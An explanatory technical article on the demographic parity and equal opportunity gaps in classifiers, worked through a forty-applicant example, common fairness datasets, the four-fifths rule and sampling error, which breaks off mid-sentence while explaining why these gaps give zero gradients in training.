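# Demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps, and the differentiable surrogates used to reduce them in training

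## Scores, thresholds and groups in a trained classifier

Demographic parity and equal opportunity are two standards for judging whether a classifier, a program that sorts people into "yes" and "no", treats groups alike. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people the classifier selects, and the equal opportunity gap is the same difference among qualified people only. Banks, employers and courts use classifiers when they decide on loans, interviews and release before trial, so a large gap can mean that one group loses out on something important.

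The usual training procedure needs quantities that change smoothly, but both gaps are calculated from yes-or-no decisions, which change abruptly. Engineers who want to reduce the gaps during training therefore use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate. Reducing the surrogate may or may not reduce the actual gap.

### From features to a decision

A binary classifier combines a person's features, which are recorded facts such as years of schooling or the number of earlier loans, into one real number, the score. Logistic regression, the simplest common case, multiplies each feature by its own weight, sums the results, and adds a constant. A neural network passes the features through several layers of intermediate sums, then takes a weighted sum of the outputs. The weights and constants are the model's parameters, $\theta$, and $f_\theta(x)$ is the score of a person with features $x$.

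A threshold turns the score into a decision. Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, predict "yes" when the score is above 0. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, allow any threshold but subtract it from the score, which moves the cutoff back to 0. Fixing the threshold at 0 and counting everyone with a higher score as selected therefore loses no generality.

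Many classifiers also convert the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at a score of 0. The score is then the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of ln 4, about 1.386, corresponds to odds of four to one and a probability of 0.8, and a score of −ln 4 corresponds to a probability of 0.2.

A group is a set of people who share a value of a protected attribute such as sex or race. A classifier can still use information about that attribute after it is deleted from the features, because other features carry the same information. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of zip codes, which can be a proxy for race.

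### Forty applicants

An invented example has forty job applicants, twenty in group A and twenty in group B. An applicant is qualified if the true label, the right answer the classifier should predict, is 1.

| Group | Score | Probability | Decision | People | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ln 4 (1.386) | 0.80 | selected | 8 | 8 |
| A | −7 | 0.001 | rejected | 12 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 0.999 | selected | 3 | 3 |
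| B | −ln 4 (−1.386) | 0.20 | rejected | 17 | 1 |

Ten people in group A and four in group B are qualified. The classifier labels 37 of the 40 people correctly and wrongly rejects three qualified people. The example is useful because the classifier's confidence is uneven. In A, its confidence is fairly high for the people it selects and close to certainty for those it rejects. In B, it is close to certainty for the people it selects and fairly high for those it rejects.

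### Loss and gradient descent

Training means searching for parameters that make the scores fit the labels, and a loss function measures the misfit. For one person with label $y$ (1 or 0) and score $f$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -y\,\log \sigma(f) - (1-y)\,\log\bigl(1-\sigma(f)\bigr).$$

Only one of the two terms applies to each person. A qualified person with probability 0.8 has a loss of −ln 0.8, or 0.22. The loss is largest for confident mistakes, so a qualified person with probability 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, and one with a score of −7 has a loss of 7.00. The average over the forty applicants is 0.52, and the two qualified people in A with a score of −7 account for two thirds of it. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) lists the hinge loss among the usual choices. It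 is also largest for confident mistakes, but it falls to zero once a score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1.

Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. It then moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

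$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,(\text{average loss}),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. For cross-entropy the arithmetic is short. The derivative of one person's loss with respect to the score is $\sigma(f) - y$, so a qualified person with probability 0.2 contributes −0.8, and raising that score lowers the loss.

Suppose the model has a constant that it adds to every score. Its entry in the gradient is the average of $\sigma(f) - y$ over all forty people. Group A's contributions sum to −3.59, mostly because of its qualified applicants, and group B's sum to +2.40, mostly because of the sixteen unqualified people to whom the model gives a 20% chance of being qualified. The average is −0.03, so with a learning rate of 1, the step raises the constant and all forty scores by 0.03. Real training takes thousands of such steps, each updating all parameters,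 and usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of people. Computing the gradient requires neither the threshold nor group membership.

### Penalties and constraints

To make training take account of a gap, an engineer can impose a constraint or add a penalty. A constraint fixes a limit: find the parameters with the lowest average loss among those that keep the size of the gap at or below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, say 0.05. A penalty folds the gap into the thing to be minimised:

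$$\text{average loss} + \lambda \times \text{gap}.$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much the gap counts relative to prediction loss. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training, and a larger value gives up more accuracy for a smaller gap. If the gap is signed, the engineer first labels the groups so that the gap starts out positive. Penalties are popular because they leave the training procedure unchanged: gradient descent still minimises a single sum, with almost no extra computation per step.

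Bendekgey and Sudderth state that every tolerance has a matching $\lambda$, at which the solution of the constrained problem also minimises the penalised sum. This is true when the loss and constraint are both convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, but not in general. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a one-variable counterexample, which is to minimise cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2, subject to sin *x* being at most one half. The solution is *x* = π/6, where cos *x* is 0.87. The penalised sum is cos *x* + λ sin *x*. For λ below 1, its minimum is at π/2, which breaks the constraint. For λ above 1, its minimum is at 0, which satisfies the constraint with room to spare but raises cos *x* to 1. No λ gives π/6, because the penalised curve bulges upward and its lowest points are always at the ends.

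Neural networks are not convex either, so the warning applies to them, although a one-variable example cannot show how often the problem occurs in practice. The work of tuning a penalty weight is easier to demonstrate. A tolerance of 0.05 is the largest gap allowed, whereas the effect of a penalty weight of 0.05 is unclear until someone trains a model with it and measures the gap. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, which limited network size rather than a fairness gap, a search for the right penalty weight took seven full training runs.

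Constrained training often uses a multiplier, a penalty weight $\lambda$ that changes during training. After each step, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the gap exceeds the tolerance and lowers it, never below zero, if the gap is under the tolerance. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a classification task that required an average probability of 70% for one class. The multiplier method met the target across a wide range of settings, but none of the fixed penalty weights they tried did. They also acknowledge that a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold for new people.

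Penalties and constraints are forms of in-processing, which changes the training itself. Pre-processing changes the data before training, and post-processing changes a trained model's thresholds or decisions but not its parameters.

### The datasets

Experiments on fairness gaps repeatedly use the same few public datasets. In the table, the figures for the first four datasets come from Le Quy and colleagues. The figures for the census tasks come from *Retiring Adult* (2021) by Ding, Hardt and colleagues, who built the tasks and distribute them in a software package called Folktables.

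| Dataset | Size | Label | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey | income above 50,000 dollars | sex, race or age |
| COMPAS | 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida | rearrest within two years | race or sex |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 clients of a Portuguese bank | client signs up for a term deposit | age or marital status |
| Law School | 20,798 US law students | passing the bar exam | race or sex |
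| CelebA | about 200,000 photographs of celebrities | one of 40 annotated traits, such as smiling | sex, as annotated |
| Folktables census tasks | 620,937 to 3,236,107 people per task (2018) | income, employment, public health insurance, address unchanged in a year, or length of commute | race, sex or age |

Being selected by a classifier can be a bad outcome. On COMPAS the positive label is rearrest, so the classifier selects the people it predicts will be arrested again. The label is also a poor measure of crime. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that it records arrests and therefore reflects where and whom the police choose to arrest.

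The sizes of these datasets vary between papers. Dropping the rows with missing values leaves 45,222 people in Adult, while Khatti and colleagues use a version with 32,561. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) lists Bank Marketing with 30,488 clients. The groups also vary. Some studies of Bank Marketing compare clients aged 25 to 60 with everyone else, whereas *FairRF* (2026) splits them into young and old at 25. The gaps that two papers report on Bank Marketing may therefore compare different people.

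Fairness research relies mainly on small tables of this kind. Fabris and colleagues counted 118 uses of Adult and 81 of COMPAS in 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021, compared with 16 of CelebA. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) repeats an earlier finding that 90% of fairness papers use at most three datasets. Much of this is habit. Influential early papers used Adult and COMPAS, and later authors needed results they could compare with them. Ding and colleagues also note that the main fairness software packages include Adult as a standard example.

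The datasets also record a protected attribute and have a label that is more common in one group than in the other, both of which an experiment on gaps requires. In the training portion of Adult that Khatti and colleagues use, 31% of men and 11% of women earn above the cut-off. Data with sensitive attributes are hard to find. European data protection law restricts the use of religion and health records, for instance. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, found religion in none of the 36 datasets they examined, though they do not think the law fully explains why such data are missing.

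Computing time probably matters too. Khatti and colleagues trained their models on a laptop, where each run took about 11 minutes for a linear model on the Law School dataset and 2.5 to 6.5 hours for a small neural network on the Adult dataset. Searching for a good penalty weight multiplies that time by the number of values tried.

Relying on so few datasets makes comparisons between methods less reliable. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) ran seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The ranking of the methods changed from one combination to the next, and none was consistently ahead. In Adult, the income threshold that defines the label is also a problem. Ding and colleagues found that 50,000 dollars was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994 but the 89th among women, so few women in the data have a positive label. When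 they rebuilt the dataset and moved the threshold, the size of the gaps changed, as did the accuracy each method lost in reducing them.

Small groups also make any measured gap noisy. Group B above has four qualified members, so changing the decision on one of them shifts the share of them selected by 25 percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects that the standard practice is still to compute one figure on a test set and compare it with a fixed cut-off. The problem persists in real datasets, even though they have more qualified people. At high income cut-offs, Ding and colleagues found too few positive labels to confidently compare methods for closing the equal opportunity gap.

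## How the two gaps are defined and what they measure

Calculating the demographic parity gap requires only the decisions and each person's group. The equal opportunity gap also requires the true labels, and much of the dispute over which gap matters is about how far to trust those labels.

### Probabilities and counts

A classifier satisfies demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, when both groups have the same selection rate. The gap is the difference between the two rates:

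$$\Delta_{DP} = P(f_\theta(x) > 0 \mid A) - P(f_\theta(x) > 0 \mid B),$$

where the vertical bar means "given membership of". These probabilities describe everyone the classifier will ever face. Nobody can observe that whole population, so researchers estimate the gap by counting people in a sample. If $S_A$ of the $N_A$ people in group A score above 0, and $S_B$ of the $N_B$ people in group B do, the estimate is

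$$\hat\Delta_{DP} = \frac{S_A}{N_A} - \frac{S_B}{N_B}.$$

Equal opportunity comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They think of label 1 as the better outcome, such as repaying a loan, and ask that people who would repay have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The gap compares selection rates among qualified people only:

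$$\Delta_{EO} = P(f_\theta(x) > 0 \mid y=1, A) - P(f_\theta(x) > 0 \mid y=1, B), \qquad \hat\Delta_{EO} = \frac{T_A}{Q_A} - \frac{T_B}{Q_B}.$$

Here $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the numbers of qualified people in groups $A$ and $B$, and $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the numbers of those people that the classifier selects.

Among the forty applicants, the classifier selects 8 of 20 people in group A and 3 of 20 in group B, so the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.15 and the demographic parity gap is 0.25. It selects 8 of the 10 qualified people in A and 3 of the 4 in B, so the true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.75 and the equal opportunity gap is 0.05. With 10 and 4 qualified people, this is the smallest nonzero gap possible, and the two rates can be equal only at 0, 0.5 or 1.

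A signed gap shows which group has the higher rate, while an absolute gap shows only the size of the difference. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines the signed difference and then requires its absolute value to stay below a tolerance, as is usual. The choice matters when researchers average over several training runs, because runs with gaps of +0.10 and −0.10 have an average signed gap of 0 but an average absolute gap of 0.10. Both forms describe a single threshold, so a model with no gap at a threshold of 0 can have a large one at another.

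Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives the ratio form, in which 1 means equality. The forty applicants have a selection ratio of 0.15/0.40, or 0.375, and a true positive ratio of 0.94. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, show that one minus the ratio equals the absolute difference divided by the larger rate. Because no rate exceeds 1, a limit on the ratio also limits the difference. A limit on the difference does not limit the ratio, since false positive rates of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by only 0.01 although one is twice the other. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They also asked five sets of authors why they had used the difference in training, and all five said that earlier papers had done so.

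The ratio has its own drawback, because it depends on which outcome one counts. The forty applicants' acceptance rates, 0.40 and 0.15, have a ratio of 0.375, while their rejection rates, 0.60 and 0.85, have a ratio of 0.71. The difference is 0.25 either way.

With more than two groups, a common choice is the highest rate minus the lowest, or the lowest divided by the highest. If a third group had a selection rate of 0.30, the demographic parity gap would still be 0.25. Another option is to compare each group with the whole population and report the largest deviation. All of these measures can miss disparities between combinations of groups that the researcher has not listed. Suppose there are equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and a classifier selects all the white men and Black women and nobody else. The selection rate is one half for each sex and each race,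 but 0 for Black men and white women.

### Equalized odds

Equal opportunity places no condition on how the classifier treats unqualified people. Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter standard, equalized odds, which requires groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people that the classifier selects. In the example, all eleven selected people are qualified, so this rate is 0 in both groups. The classifier fails equalized odds only because its true positive rates differ by 0.05.

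Equalized odds, the stricter standard, can reduce a lender's profit more than equal opportunity does. Hardt and colleagues compared the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups and a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. Using the most profitable thresholds under each rule, a single threshold for everybody earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The scores predict default better for white borrowers, but under equalized odds the lender can't use that extra accuracy and has to treat every group as inaccurately as the one the scores predict worst.

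Among borrowers who would not default, Black borrowers had a much harder time getting a loan than white or Asian borrowers under the single threshold, while the reverse was true under demographic parity. The profit figures depend on one lender's costs and one set of scores, so they would differ for a lender with other costs.

### What closing one gap does to the other

Suppose the employer wants to close the demographic parity gap among the forty applicants. Group B needs five more selections to reach eight. All 17 rejected people in B have the same score, so no threshold can separate them, and the employer has to draw lots. Only one of the 17 is qualified, and that person has a 5/17 (29%) chance of being drawn. If they are drawn, the true positive rate in B rises to 1 and the equal opportunity gap becomes −0.20. Otherwise the gap stays at 0.05. Either way, at least four unqualified people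 in B get the job, while no unqualified people in A do.

The employer could also level down by rejecting five of the selected people in A, all of whom are qualified. Both selection rates would then be 0.15, but the true positive rate in A would fall to 0.30, and the equal opportunity gap would move from 0.05 to −0.45.

A perfect classifier would select the ten qualified people in A and the four in B, closing the equal opportunity gap but widening the demographic parity gap from 0.25 to 0.30.

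The same holds on real data. A perfect predictor selects each group at its base rate, the share of the group with label 1. In the Adult training data, the base rates are 0.31 for men and 0.11 for women, so a perfect predictor has a demographic parity gap of about 0.20 and an equal opportunity gap of 0. The table gives the corresponding figures for five more cases. The Law School base rates come from Khatti and colleagues, and the others come from *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025).

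| Dataset and label | Groups | Base rates | Perfect predictor's demographic parity gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School, passes the bar | by race | 0.92 and 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Adult, high income | married and not married | 0.45 and 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| COMPAS, no new offence | white and Black | 0.61 and 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| German credit, good risk | over 25, and 25 or under | 0.73 and 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
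| Folktables, employed | white and other | 0.57 and 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

However, a useless classifier can pass both tests. A model that rejects everyone has a selection rate of 0 and a true positive rate of 0 in both groups. It is also right 75.6% of the time on the Adult training data, because most people there have low incomes. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) also notes that constant predictions and random guessing can pass both tests. A small gap therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

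### The dispute over demographic parity

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard objection to demographic parity, that equal selection rates don't restrict who is selected. It describes a firm that deliberately invites unqualified members of a minority to build a case that there is no point in considering the group. In the example of forty applicants, if the employer picks five of the sixteen unqualified people in B, the demographic parity gap closes and the equal opportunity gap stays at 0.05. Both gaps are then small, and only the false positive rate of 5/16 in group B reveals the scheme.

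Even without malice, a selection process can satisfy demographic parity while choosing the wrong people from a group. Dwork and colleagues imagine a culture that steers its most talented students into engineering, while the rest of society steers its own into finance. A recruiter who looks for talent only among economists will miss the most talented people from that culture, even if it selects from both groups at equal rates. Hardt and colleagues add that this tends to happen when a group has little training data, because the classifier then cannot identify the group's qualified members. They also object that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor wherever base rates differ, though they think such a predictor can hardly be called discriminatory.

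Demographic parity can nevertheless be measured without labels, which Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give as the reason it appears in many legal and professional frameworks. Labels can be unavailable, as when a bank rejects an applicant and never learns whether that person would have repaid. Demographic parity also neutralizes proxies such as zip codes, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge, because when selection rates are equal, nothing about a person's group can be inferred from the decision they received.

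There is also a moral argument, which Dwork and colleagues link to affirmative action. A measure of merit may miss potential that people could not develop because they lacked schooling or money. On this view, the strongest members of a disadvantaged group are comparable to the strongest members of the other group, even if their measured qualifications are lower. Differences in base rates are then part of the injustice, and a standard that accepts them perpetuates it.

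Whether this argument succeeds depends on why the base rates differ and what the decision is for. It is more persuasive for a training programme, which can develop a person's potential, than for a loan that the person may be unable to repay.

### The dispute over equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues defend equal opportunity partly because of the incentives it creates. Suppose a lender's model predicts poorly for a small group. Without a fairness rule, the model approves few people in that group, so creditworthy members are denied loans. If the lender has to approve creditworthy people at equal rates across groups, it must lend more freely in the group it predicts badly, and some of those loans will fail. The lender then loses money because of its poor predictions, which gives it a reason to improve them by collecting better features or more data.

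The main weakness of the equal opportunity gap is that it depends on labels, which can be inaccurate. The arrest labels in COMPAS are one example. Ceccon and colleagues give another from medicine, where doctors miss more illness among people with poor access to care. Hardt and colleagues warn of this problem themselves and ask for scrutiny of the target variable in each application.

Wrong labels can hide a large equal opportunity gap, as the example of the forty applicants shows. Suppose the labels come from past managers who wrongly marked four qualified applicants in B as unqualified, and the classifier rejected all four. Group B then has eight qualified applicants, of whom the classifier selected three. Its actual true positive rate is 0.375 and the actual equal opportunity gap is 0.425, but the measured gap is still 0.05. The demographic parity gap remains 0.25 because it doesn't depend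 on the labels.

Labeling errors that affect qualified people at random distort the measurement less, because the share selected among the remaining qualified people stays about the same. The distortion is greatest when the same qualified people are both mislabeled and denied the job, which is likely when a model has learned from biased labels. Ceccon and colleagues tested the effect of such labels by changing positive labels to negative for the disadvantaged group in the training data, while leaving the test data unaltered. In their experiments, label bias harmed fairness more than a shortage of training examples from the group, a problem that gets more attention in the literature.

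Both gaps also fail to distinguish some situations that seem morally different. Hardt and colleagues describe two. In one, the most accurate score combines a relevant feature, such as a driving record, with a proxy for the protected attribute, such as the language a family speaks at home. In the other, the most accurate score uses only income, which directly determines repayment and happens to differ between groups. Only the first score looks like profiling. Hardt and colleagues construct numerical versions in which the label, the group and the score have the same joint distribution, so any test that uses only these quantities gives the same result for both. They conclude that a violation is a reason to investigate but does not prove unfairness, and that passing does not prove fairness.

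### When both can hold

A group's selection rate depends on its base rate $b$, its true positive rate and its false positive rate:

$$\text{selection rate} = b \times \text{TPR} + (1-b)\times \text{FPR}.$$

If a classifier satisfies equalized odds, both groups share the same TPR and FPR, and subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

$$\Delta_{DP} = (b_A - b_B)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}).$$

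This product is zero only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. A classifier with equal TPR and FPR selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it is no better than a lottery. Bargh and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different route and illustrate it with an invented mortgage example. One group has 6,000 applicants, a third of whom repay, and the other has 2,000, a tenth of whom repay. In both groups, the classifier approves 30% of those who repay and 30% of those who do not. This satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds but is of no use to the bank. Bargh and colleagues recommend comparing base rates before imposing demographic parity.

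Equal opportunity does not constrain the false positive rate, so a classifier can satisfy both it and demographic parity even when base rates differ. The false positive rates will then differ between groups. The employer in the example could select all ten qualified people in A, and all four qualified people plus six unqualified ones in B. Both selection rates are then 0.50 and both true positive rates are 1, so both gaps are zero, but the false positive rate is 0 in A and 0.375 in B. People who see the six extra selections as compensation for past disadvantage may accept this result, but rejected applicants in A may not.

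A related conflict involves precision, the share of selected people who turn out to be qualified. The definitions imply that

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times\text{TPR}.$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, and the predictions are imperfect, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. This constraint was behind the controversy over COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Bargh and colleagues recount that the tool was fair when judged by precision, but a later study found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Ceccon and colleagues give reoffending rates of 0.52 for Black defendants and 0.39 for white defendants. At those rates, a tool with equal precision and equal true positive rates would have a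 false positive rate 1.7 times as high for Black defendants. Adjusting thresholds cannot remove all these differences at once, so someone has to decide which errors matter most.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known legal use of a selection ratio is the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, which means harm to a group, whether or not the employer intended to discriminate. An employer can respond by showing that the selection method is related to the job. The 80% threshold is a rule of thumb, since the guidelines also take small numbers and statistical significance into account.

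The employer's selections from the forty applicants fail, with a ratio of 0.375. To pass, the employer would have to select seven people in B instead of three, since six would give a ratio of only 0.75. A perfect classifier also fails, with a ratio of 0.40, as would perfect predictors on four of the five datasets in the table above.

The legal standing of the rule has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability, the doctrine that lets courts find discrimination from effects alone. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* and Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026). The commission argued that these cases exceed its authority and in effect force companies to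 make decisions based on race. In October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

The rule itself may be rescinded next. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (2026) reported that the commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring, which appear to be the Uniform Guidelines.

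Withdrawal would not abolish disparate impact in employment. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Workers can still sue, and courts were never bound by the 80% figure. Machine learning researchers also use the figure apart from its legal role. Khatti and colleagues, for instance, used 0.8 as one of the limits they imposed during training.

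### One name, several quantities

Papers can compute an "equal opportunity" figure from different rates. Yeh and colleagues use the false negative rate, the share of qualified people the classifier rejects, as do Bendekgey and Sudderth for COMPAS in the supplement to their paper. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so the difference between groups keeps its size and changes sign, but the ratio changes. For the forty applicants, the false negative rates are 0.20 and 0.25, which gives a ratio of 0.80, compared with 0.94 for the true positive rates.

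The choice of which outcome to code as label 1 affects the equal opportunity gap more than the demographic parity gap. On COMPAS, Ceccon and colleagues use label 1 for "no new offence", whereas many papers use it for rearrest. Reversing the code only flips the sign of the demographic parity gap, but it changes which people the equal opportunity gap compares. Hardt and colleagues treat label 1 as the better outcome, so to follow them when rearrest is label 1, a researcher has to condition on label 0 and compare the people who were not rearrested.

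Khatti and colleagues use the name for yet another quantity. Their table of dataset statistics lists an "equal opportunity violation" of 0.6974 for Adult under a model that predicts every label correctly. The usual definition would give 0. Their number is the share of men among high earners, 0.8487, minus the share of women, 0.1513, and does not involve a true positive rate. A dataset with many more men than women would have a large value even if both sexes were equally likely to earn a high income.

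### Sampling error

A measured gap comes from a sample, and another sample would give another number. If the people in each group are independent draws from a population, the variance of the measured demographic parity gap is

$$\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{N_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{N_B}\;\le\;\frac14\left(\frac1{N_A}+\frac1{N_B}\right),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the true selection rates. The bound holds because $p(1-p)$ is never more than a quarter. Its square root limits the standard error, the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one.

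For two groups of twenty, the standard error is at most 0.16. The measured rates give 0.14, so a rough 95% interval for the gap of 0.25 runs from −0.02 to 0.52. The selection rates fall far short of the four-fifths rule, but the interval includes zero, so the data do not quite rule out equal selection rates. With ten times as many people and the same rates, the standard error would be about 0.04 and the gap would be clearly different from zero.

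The equal opportunity gap is harder to estimate precisely because it uses only the qualified people in each group. Its standard error has the same formula, with $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ in place of $N_A$ and $N_B$. With ten and four qualified applicants, the standard error at the measured rates is 0.25, five times the gap itself, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.54.

Large datasets reduce sampling noise but do not remove it. Khatti and colleagues' training portion of Adult has 17,436 men and 8,612 women, so the bound on the standard error of the demographic parity gap is 0.007. Only 5,391 of the men and 963 of the women have high incomes, which raises the bound for the equal opportunity gap to 0.017. Their test portion is a quarter of the size. If its proportions are the same, both bounds double, and with a bound of 0.035 for equal opportunity, a measured gap of 0.05 could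 be noise.

Keeping the bound on the standard error to 0.025, half of a 0.05 tolerance, takes 800 people from each group for the demographic parity gap and 800 qualified people from each group for the equal opportunity gap. At Adult's base rates, finding that many qualified people means sampling about 2,600 men and 7,200 women.

When two groups have the same true selection rate, noise can only push the measured absolute gap above zero. For two groups of twenty with a true rate of 0.3, the measured absolute gap averages roughly 0.12. Taking the highest rate minus the lowest over many small groups exaggerates the gap further.

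Fixed cut-offs such as four fifths, which Ferrara objects to, therefore raise false alarms in small groups and miss real differences in large ones. Ferrara instead uses a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error, for large groups and a Bayesian calculation for small ones. Some groups have too little data to detect any plausible gap, and Ferrara recommends that auditors report this openly. For the forty applicants, the Wald statistic is 1.8 for demographic parity, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96, and 0.2 for equal opportunity.

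## Why the gaps cannot guide gradient descent

When computed from a finite number of people, both gaps change only when someone's score crosses the threshold. Between crossings they are constant, so their gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot use them to update the model.

### A staircase

The forty applicants have only four distinct scores, so it is easy to list every value the gaps take as the threshold moves. Each threshold range includes its lower end because applicants are selected only if their score is above the threshold.

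| Threshold | Selected in A | Selected in B | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −7 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| −7 to −1.386 | 8 | 20 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| −1.386 to 1.386 | 8 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1.386 to 7 | 0 | 3 | −0.15 | −0.75 |
| 7 or above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold has the same effect on decisions as raising the constant that the model adds to every score. If training raises the constant by 1, all forty scores rise but no decision changes, so the demographic parity gap stays at 0.25. If training raises it by slightly more than 1.386, the classifier selects 17 more people in B at once and the gap jumps to −0.60.

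Suppose the engineer adds the penalty λ × gap to the loss. The loss alone gives the constant a gradient of −0.03, and the penalty adds λ × 0 because the gap's gradient is zero, so the next step is the same whether λ is 1 or 1,000. The multiplier method keeps raising λ because the gap of 0.25 exceeds the tolerance, but λ still multiplies zero. The loss may eventually move some people across the threshold, but the penalty would not have caused any improvement in the gap.

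This is true of every parameter, not only the constant. As long as nobody's score is exactly 0, a small enough change in the parameters leaves everyone on the same side of the threshold. Exact zeros are rare because, with the other parameters fixed, each person's score is 0 at only one value of the constant. The gradient is therefore zero "almost everywhere", as Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) point out in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* for any constraint on counts or proportions.

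The gap has no gradient at its jumps. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) describes step functions as "not even semi-differentiable". At a jump, the slope on one side is infinite. The hinge loss also has no derivative at the corner where it reaches zero, but the slopes on both sides of that corner are finite, so training can use either.

Training software may return a zero gradient without warning the engineer. It computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to each operation in a program, and the derivative of a step function is zero everywhere except at its jump. *Unbiased Monte Carlo Greeks for Discontinuous Payoffs* (2026) describes the same problem in finance, where the zero derivative doesn't show how the value of a contract with an all-or-nothing payout responds to the market.

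People in real datasets seldom share a score as the forty applicants do, so they usually cross the threshold one at a time. Each crossing changes the selection rate of that person's group by one over the group's size, which in the Adult training data is 0.00006 for men and 0.00012 for women. The steps in the true positive rates are larger, at 0.0002 for men and 0.001 for women, because only high earners count toward them. A graph of these rates would look like a smooth curve, but it would still be made of flat steps, where the gradient is zero.

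More data does not help, because the average derivative of a step function is 0 however many samples there are. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows more generally that, for a function with jumps, the average of the derivatives over random samples does not converge to the derivative of the averaged function. The paper deals with a similar problem in robotics, where forces change abruptly when a robot touches something.

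### The gap in the whole population

The gap in the whole population can have a useful gradient even though the gap in every sample from it has none. Suppose the scores in group A have a density $p_A$, so that the share of the group with scores in a short interval is about the density there times the interval's length. Raising the constant $c$ by a small amount $h$ selects the people whose scores were between $-h$ and 0. Their share of the group is about $p_A(0) \times h$, so

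$$\frac{d}{dc}P(f_\theta(x)>0\mid A) = p_A(0), \qquad \frac{d\Delta_{DP}}{dc} = p_A(0)-p_B(0).$$

Suppose two large groups have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and selection rates of 0.40 and 0.15, as in the example. The densities at the threshold are 0.386 and 0.233, so raising the constant by 0.1 widens the gap by about 0.015, and lowering it narrows the gap. The same rule applies to the equal opportunity gap, using the densities of qualified people's scores.

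For other parameters, the effect also depends on how strongly each parameter moves the scores of borderline people. Fries (2018), in *Stochastic Algorithmic Differentiation of (Expectations of) Discontinuous Functions (Indicator Functions)*, derives the general formula with all-or-nothing financial contracts in mind. For a selection rate it becomes

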